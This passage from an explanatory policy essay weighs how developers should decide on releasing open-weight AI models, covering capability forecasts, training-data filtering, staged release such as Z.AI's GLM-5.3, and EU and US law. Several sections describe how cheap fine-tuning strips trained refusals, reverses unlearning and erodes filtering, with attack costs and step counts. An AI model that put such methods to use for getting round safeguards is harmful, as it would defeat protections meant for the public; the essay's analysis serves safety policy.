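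Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting thresholds, was 17%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 39% on this, the lowest such figure in any of the four areas. The scores cover many things besides later gains, so they are only indirect evidence that companies neglect the subject. They also measure written promises, which may differ from what companies do.

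Two findings matter more for a release decision. First, several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards weaken collectively. This makes the drifting baseline part of company policy. Second, phrases such as "may consider" leave companies free to decide what happens when a model reaches a threshold, and a buffer is of little use if nobody has committed to act on it. The advice to keep checking safeguards also assumes that the developer hosts the model.

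Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open weights. They rate a model by its "upper envelope", the most that a strong attacker could extract from it. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its users are more varied and the developer cannot restrict them after release. They don't say how much lower.

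This advice is stricter than the release-day rule, but it only partly accounts for methods developed after release. The upper envelope isn't tied to a date. The lower threshold compensates for the developer's loss of control rather than for the invention of better methods, although a large enough margin would help with both. The framework also bases acceptable risk on how well a society can withstand harm at the time of release. Tse and colleagues ask developers to test again whenever training methods, tools or agent abilities change materially. Retesting could prevent a mistake if the model is still awaiting release, but once the weights are public it can only warn people, and the framework leaves others to deal with a published model later found to be unacceptable.

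The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a model in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and any modified versions that others might make. The developer should restrict or stage the release in the middle zone and suspend it in the highest. Adding a date to the test for full publication, for example "including modifications with methods likely to exist by September 2028", would bring it close to the worst-case rule.

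### The case against judging the future

AI Frontiers published the fullest argument against precaution in August 2025. The essay's main objection is that developers and legislators are settling on a policy of releasing models behind the frontier while keeping frontier models secret, without evidence strong enough to justify the drawbacks.

Part of the loss from waiting is the work that people never get to do. The essay counts more than 38,000 models that people had derived from Mistral's releases, 140,000 from Meta's Llama and 160,000 from Alibaba's Qwen. Even allowing for duplicates, this is a lot of adaptation for purposes the original developers didn't serve. The worked example includes this loss as the 10 lost in the first period, but it assumes the developer must either publish or do nothing. If the developer hosts the model while it waits and provides 6 of the 10, the loss falls to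 4, and the turning point for a rival release rises from 26% to about 70%. Hosting doesn't help people who need to run the model offline or study its weights, so the share of the benefit it preserves depends on who the users are.

A second drawback is the concentration of power. The essay warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies and cannot inspect or change those tools. The Astral Codex Ten blogger expects open weights to prove unsustainable but makes the same argument for giving them a chance. Others suspect the motives of those who want restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

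The concentration of power that results from withholding weights is hard to include in the calculation, because it comes from many decisions taken together. One developer holding back one model for four months concentrates very little power, but a rule that keeps every open model two years behind the frontier could concentrate a great deal, and the effect might be as hard to reverse as a release. One response is to restrict only the few models that need it, which would leave most open models unaffected. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety, and note that very small models appear on the same list of popular open models as ones about 400 times larger. The concern remains for models at the frontier, where both the power and the danger are greatest.

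The essay and Özcan's team disagree most sharply about the burden of proof. The essay would require confident evidence of harm before anyone restricts a model, while Özcan and colleagues would open an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks effectively. When the evidence is thin, as it usually is for later gains in capability, the default decides the outcome. The essay discounts a risk when confidence in the estimate is low, but option value gives a more precise answer. If further testing could resolve the doubt, low confidence is a reason to wait for the result. If nothing could resolve it soon, waiting gains no information, and the choice depends on the average outcome, or on the worst case if the harm would be catastrophic.

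Some of the essay's evidence is also out of date. In August 2025 it described the advantages that the best models gave bad actors as negligible. Since Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox with GLM-5.3, the essay's standard of specific evidence has been much easier to meet for hacking, but the evidence for biology is still mostly indirect.

The essay does accept some duties for developers at the frontier. It says governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that accounts for "known and foreseeable risks". The effect of that requirement would depend heavily on whether later gains count as foreseeable, and after Llama 3.1 405B it is hard to argue that they don't.

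### Amodei's answer to the company letter

Dario Amodei answered the company letter on 27 July 2026, after critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight AI to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In a statement published by Anthropic, he said the company had never advocated one. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would do nothing about cyber or biological attacks, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

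He proposed mandatory safety testing before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). He welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He wants to use the tests to find out whether open models are more dangerous, instead of deciding in advance. To be effective, the testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

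The proposal bases its standard on tests at release. It doesn't include a margin for later methods or a date for which testers should estimate a model's abilities, though regulators could add either. Without them, a model could pass in July and become dangerous the following spring, even though its developer had complied with the rules throughout.

The statement also leaves open what should happen to an open model that fails testing. The Astral Codex Ten blogger finds Amodei's support for open models without dangerous capabilities ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If testing showed that they did, a rule that blocked their release would in effect ban the strongest open models. Amodei points to a possible solution in research by Anthropic and AE Studio, an AI company, on training models in modules. Tse and colleagues describe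 similar work that could let a developer withhold the module containing a dangerous ability, but they say researchers have shown this only at small scale.

### How long is "eventually"?

Critics of an eventual-capability standard can fairly object that it sets no time limit. Given enough time, people will build systems that can do almost anything around any set of weights. If a tester credited everything such a system did to the weights, no model would count as safe to publish, including ones that are years old.

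A developer can avoid this by running the same helper program with an older open model and counting only the difference.

The standard also needs an end date, and how much the date matters depends on the rule. Under the expected-risk rule, a later end date changes little once a better open model of the same size and running cost is available, because the release then adds almost no harm. If rivals stop publishing models, the release keeps adding harm, so the end date has to be later. The worst-case estimate doesn't depend on rivals' models, so each extra year can only raise it, and with no end date the rule forbids every release.

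For hacking, a reasonable end date is when defenders have repaired most of the flaws the model could exploit or when a stronger open model has replaced it, whichever comes first. That will probably take a year or two. For biology, the end date could be much later because the defences take longer to build. Nobody has yet checked a forecast of gains on fixed weights over even two years, so the developer of a model with dangerous biological ability would have no reliable upper estimate for most of that period. It would have to withhold the weights under the worst-case rule, but under the waiting rule it would first have to name an experiment that could change its mind.

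## Choosing how to release, and what remains possible afterwards

Besides keeping the weights or publishing them as they are, the developer of the hypothetical hacking model can train it differently, publish a smaller model, or give people access in stages and stop if the results are bad. For each measure, the developer should ask whether it reduces what the weights can eventually do or only lowers their score on release day. Measures that lower only the score still help against accidents and casual misuse, but they are no reason for the developer to lower its forecast for September 2028.

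### Safeguards added to a finished model

People can strip trained refusals from a model in minutes, so researchers have tried to remove the dangerous knowledge itself after training, a method called unlearning. Unlearning has held up little better. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it, and Tse and colleagues add that the usual tests of such defences can make them look more durable than they are.

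Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make this harder. The useful measure for a release decision is therefore how much money, time and specialist data an attacker needs to restore the ability that the safeguard suppressed. A safeguard that can be undone for a few dollars doesn't reduce what attackers can eventually do, but one that takes hundreds of thousands of dollars to undo may keep the ability from most attackers for as long as the cost stays high.

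### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also filter the model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without most of the material related to biological threats.

The filter first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking and were kept. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text, then checked the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, which was 8.4% of those in the main phase of training.

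The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapons maker would need. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the team removed questions that other models had guessed from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance when the team hid the options. The team found no loss on tests of common sense, reading, and general knowledge outside biology.

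The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning each one on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from threat-related biology papers, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly broke circuit breaking, a leading safeguard that scrambles a finished model's internal handling of a subject, but it gave the filtered models no dangerous knowledge. A company that adapts a filtered model for its own purposes is therefore unlikely to remove the protection by accident.

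The attack was still small. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the text in the models' original training. The fine-tuning took 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost roughly $150 at the hourly price in the Princeton study of hacking agents. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the real obstacle, because the WMDP tests and documents cost their makers over $200,000 and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible for 2025, but stronger models may make that work cheaper, so a developer shouldn't assume that the obstacle will last for the whole period of its forecast.

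### Later tests of filtering

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They targeted medical knowledge, while trying to preserve biology, because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they filtered whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. If training compute grows fivefold each year, as in the worked forecast, these factors equal about 5.5 and 2.1 years of growth.

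Those figures describe the models before anyone fine-tunes them on medicine. Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of that fine-tuning, and found filtering ten times as robust to it as a leading unlearning method. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging, but GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights, more than 400 times as many as their largest model. Casper and colleagues, however, note that a filter OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective, and suggest that success depends on the filter's details and how broad a subject it covers.

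Besides filtering out text on an unwanted subject, a developer can train the model to do worse on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and inserted training steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. To bring a 1-billion-weight model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

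It is uncertain how much of this resistance would survive a better attack. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, re-tested the *Deep Ignorance* models in small runs and found that the advantage of filtering could shrink, vanish or reverse when the attacker first made an adjustment that took few resources. They limit that finding to their own runs, but it is a reason not to use a figure such as "ten times" in a forecast. A resistance figure holds only for the attacks the testers tried, and capability tests done on release day have the same weakness.

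There is also less evidence about models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of prose. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work on Evo 2, a genome model whose developers excluded viral genomes from its training data. Fine-tuning it on the excluded data improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both helpful and harmful uses. Nobody had trained an unfiltered version for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

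### Two things a filter leaves in place

A filtered model can still use facts that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and attached a short scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text.

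The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document doesn't need the model to read it. That is true of a single fact, but less convincing for a task that requires finding, comparing and applying many documents, and search tools and agent programs for such work keep improving. Filtering therefore reduces the eventual capability that depends on what the model remembers, but later tools can restore some of it. It is suited to harms for which rare knowledge is the main obstacle, especially when that knowledge is hard to find in public.

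For hacking, the difficulty is more basic because attackers and programmers need nearly the same skills. Bengio and colleagues give this as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness. A developer could filter out descriptions of known attacks, but a model that reads code well, runs commands and learns from errors would still have most of the abilities an attacker wants. According to My Big Plunge, Z.AI reported that GLM-5.3's cyber ability rose faster than the company had expected as it expanded training that also improved coding. Filtering would therefore probably change the forecast for the invented hacking model very little, and the developer has to rely on the form of release instead.

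### Which measures lower eventual capability

| Measure | Release-day score | Eventual capability |
|---|---|---|
| External filters supplied with the model | Lower for people who leave them on | Unchanged |
| Trained refusals | Lower | Unchanged |
| Unlearning or circuit breaking | Lower | Almost unchanged |
| Filtered training data | Lower | Lower for harms that depend on remembered facts, at least for a time |
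| Filtering plus suppression during pre-training | Lower | Possibly lower still, on evidence from small models and medical text |
| Publishing a smaller model | Lower | Lower on most tasks |

The last measure, releasing a smaller model, is the least discussed and may be the most dependable. In the study of 7,000 checkpoints, the best scores anyone obtained rose steadily with pre-training compute, so a smaller model scores lower today and has a lower ceiling on most tasks. But it is also less useful, and more attackers can afford to run it because it needs less expensive hardware. A developer would have to compare it with rivals of the same size.

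The UK AI Security Institute's August 2025 post, *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, covers a wider range of measures. Its researchers single out two as among the most important. Training data curation reduces the risk, and an audit with full access to the weights, including malicious fine-tuning, measures it. They describe their ratings as best guesses that further research could change, and say that none of the measures guarantees safety. The high rating for data filtering is not an independent judgement, because several of the institute's researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, which had appeared three weeks earlier. The rating also predates the re-test by Rosati's team. The case for full-access audits is stronger because it does not depend on any particular safeguard working.

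An auditor who tests only the finished model can't tell whether a low score comes from filtered training data or from good refusals. Testing the model again after malicious fine-tuning lets the auditor distinguish the two.

### What each form of release can teach

A developer can give people five kinds of access, each wider than the last. They differ in what the developer learns and in whether it can still reverse its decision.

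| Form of release | What the developer could learn | Can it still stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay, with no outside access | How the weights respond to new public methods that its own staff try | Yes |
| Vetted partners, on the developer's machines | What specialists can make the model do, including after fine-tuning if the developer allows it | Yes |
| Hosted access for the public | How people really use the model, and which agent programs work best with it | Yes, although people keep the answers they have received |
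| Weights sent to approved users | What outside researchers find when they can change anything | Only until somebody leaks a copy |
| Full publication | What everyone can do with the weights | No |

Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved users, and within weeks they were on a public message board. A developer should treat this kind of release as publication with a short and unpredictable delay. It can instead give researchers most of the same access by letting them fine-tune and inspect the model on the developer's machines.

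Ordinary hosted access reveals a great deal about the model as shipped, such as which jailbreaks work, but very little about what fine-tuning could add. A hosted fine-tuning service would fill that gap by letting outsiders train the model on their own data without holding the weights. Tse and colleagues note that customers can use such a service to override a hosted model's safeguards, so the developer would do better to limit it to registered users and monitor what they train. Hosted fine-tuning probably reveals more about the model's eventual capability than any other stage before publication.

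A developer can also publish a model trained on filtered data and host one trained on the full data for vetted biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for hosted models, in which trusted users get a filtered model along with a database of the missing material. This relies on the model's ability to use facts supplied at run time, which is a weakness when weights are published.

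None of these stages has much option value unless the developer decides beforehand what would make it stop. The developer of the hacking model might write down the following plan in March 2027:

1. April and May: three security firms fine-tune the model on the developer's machines and build agent programs for it. If any of them gets into more than 3 of the 20 practice networks, the weights stay private.
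2. June and July: the public can use the hosted model, and registered companies can fine-tune it. The developer repeats the test with the best outside agent program each month, and the same limit applies.
3. August: if the limit has held, the developer publishes the weights. If it hasn't, the developer goes on hosting this model and considers publishing a smaller one.

This plan would catch a better agent program that appeared in June 2027 but miss one that appeared in September 2028, so the forecast and the safety buffer are still necessary. It does provide four months of results in place of guesses, and people with an internet connection get most of the benefits starting in June.

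### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 is the clearest recent example of a staged release by a leading open-weight developer. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) described the model as an update focused on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity. Vetted security partners examined it first. On 14 August 2026, Z.AI opened it to customers of its coding products and API, and promised to release the weights in roughly two weeks. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reported that Z.AI released them as promised, after about two weeks of what the company called safety evaluation and hardening.

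If Z.AI let its partners fine-tune the model, the partner stage could have shown what skilled attackers would do with it. The hosted stage could have shown how customers used the model and tried to get around its safeguards. The order of the stages was right, and few other companies have done as much with a model this capable.

The public hosted stage was too short to show much about later capability gains, and announcing the release date of the weights in advance made it harder to stop the release. Hardening the model would have lowered its eventual capability only if it went beyond refusals and filters. If the hosted stage had run until the end of October and Z.AI had given Epoch AI permission to test, Epoch could have got the results of its later attacks on Firefox while the company was still able to hold back the weights.

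Z.AI could also have ended the stage once enough flaws had been repaired, instead of on a set date. It rated 1,097 of the 2,436 flaws it had found in open-source projects as medium or high in severity. Waiting until the projects had repaired, say, 80% of these would have reduced harm directly, whatever the company learned in the meantime. Such a rule also needs a final date, because some projects have nobody to make the repair and a rival may publish a similar model first.

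The licence has an unusual condition. IlSoftware.it reports that some companies selling access to the model must pass a security review by Z.AI once their revenue exceeds a threshold. Many people will use the model through such companies because it is so large that running it requires expensive hardware. The condition therefore gives Z.AI some influence over these companies, but a criminal group that runs its own copy will ignore it.

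### After the weights are public

Once copies are in circulation, the developer can no longer lower what the weights can do. It can still reduce the harm.

Hosting sites are the first option after a release, because they can act within hours. The UK AI Security Institute recommends that the developer of a harmful model halt downloads, which slows the spread, and publish a safer version so that people lose interest in the old one. The replacement has to be good enough for ordinary users to switch, but if it is also better at the dangerous task, it gives attackers a more capable model. Training the replacement on filtered data avoids this for biology. For hacking, there may be no good replacement, because a model's hacking skill and its usefulness go together. Sites can also enforce the original terms on altered versions, although Tse and colleagues cite evidence that these restrictions often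 disappear when people upload such versions.

Somebody also has to monitor the thousands of altered versions. Researchers can sometimes infer which base model a variant came from, and developers can hide an identifying mark in the weights. The institute compares these methods to fingerprints, which a careful criminal can avoid leaving but which still help investigators. It thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt these methods. Tse and colleagues also suggest studying abuse of similar hosted models, for which companies keep records, to learn what people are probably doing with the downloaded ones.

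Identifying a variant reveals little about what it can do. To find out, the developer has to repeat its release-day tests on the few strongest versions, using the newest agent programs, perhaps every three months. In the invented case, quarterly tests would have produced the result of 9 in 20 networks in September 2028 without depending on a curious outsider. The developer should set aside money for these tests before it publishes the weights, because the model will no longer be earning any when the tests are due.

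A worrying result is useful only if it reaches people who can act on it. Other developers could copy Z.AI's public ledger, which lists the flaws its models have found and whether it has disclosed them. Warning about a new method takes more care than warning about a single flaw, because a full description would also help attackers. The developer could give the details privately to software makers and national cybersecurity agencies, and tell the public only how urgent the repairs are. It would need contacts who will respond before a test first produces an alarming result.

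The last measure is to strengthen the likely targets of attack, for example by patching hospital software faster and screening more DNA orders. This also protects against models from other developers, including those that never agreed to release in stages, so it is worth paying for even when one release adds little risk. But it takes time. The two months' warning in the invented case may be enough to install an urgent patch but not to replace old equipment.

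### The law on published and modified models

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, even if the models are published under an open licence. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the Act's Code of Practice, these providers must evaluate their models, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity protections. A provider of open weights can do the testing before publication, but will struggle to track incidents because it cannot see what happens on other people's machines.

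Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one when the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modification should have used more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1%, so by that rule nearly everyone who strips out safeguards or adds a dangerous skill would escape a provider's duties. What they do with the result may still be a crime under other laws. Tse and colleagues say it is unsettled who is responsible when somebody modifies an open model to cause harm.

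The rule of thumb measures effort, but most of the gains in eventual capability described earlier came from methods that took little effort. A regulator who wanted the law to depend on capability would have to test what the modified model can do.

In the United States, export controls are easier to apply to closed models than to open ones. According to Lawfare, the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the country's first use of export controls on an AI model instead of on chips. The legal basis is disputable even for hosted models because, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, the existing rules do not count "theoretical or potential access" to technology as releasing it. The day after the directive, Z.AI published GLM-5.2 under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it.

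Export controls largely don't cover published weights. A rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that it excluded open-weight models. The Commerce Department announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, explains that the exclusion rested on an older principle of export law, under which technology counts as "published", and so falls outside the controls, once people can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Publishing a model's weights therefore exempts them from the controls and also makes them impossible to recall.

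Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious ones are the weights before publication and the supply of chips. American rules can do little about weights that a Chinese company publishes. Limits on chips can make it harder to train such a model or to run one the size of GLM-5.3, but they hardly affect a model like Meta's Muse Glimmer, which people can run on their own computers.
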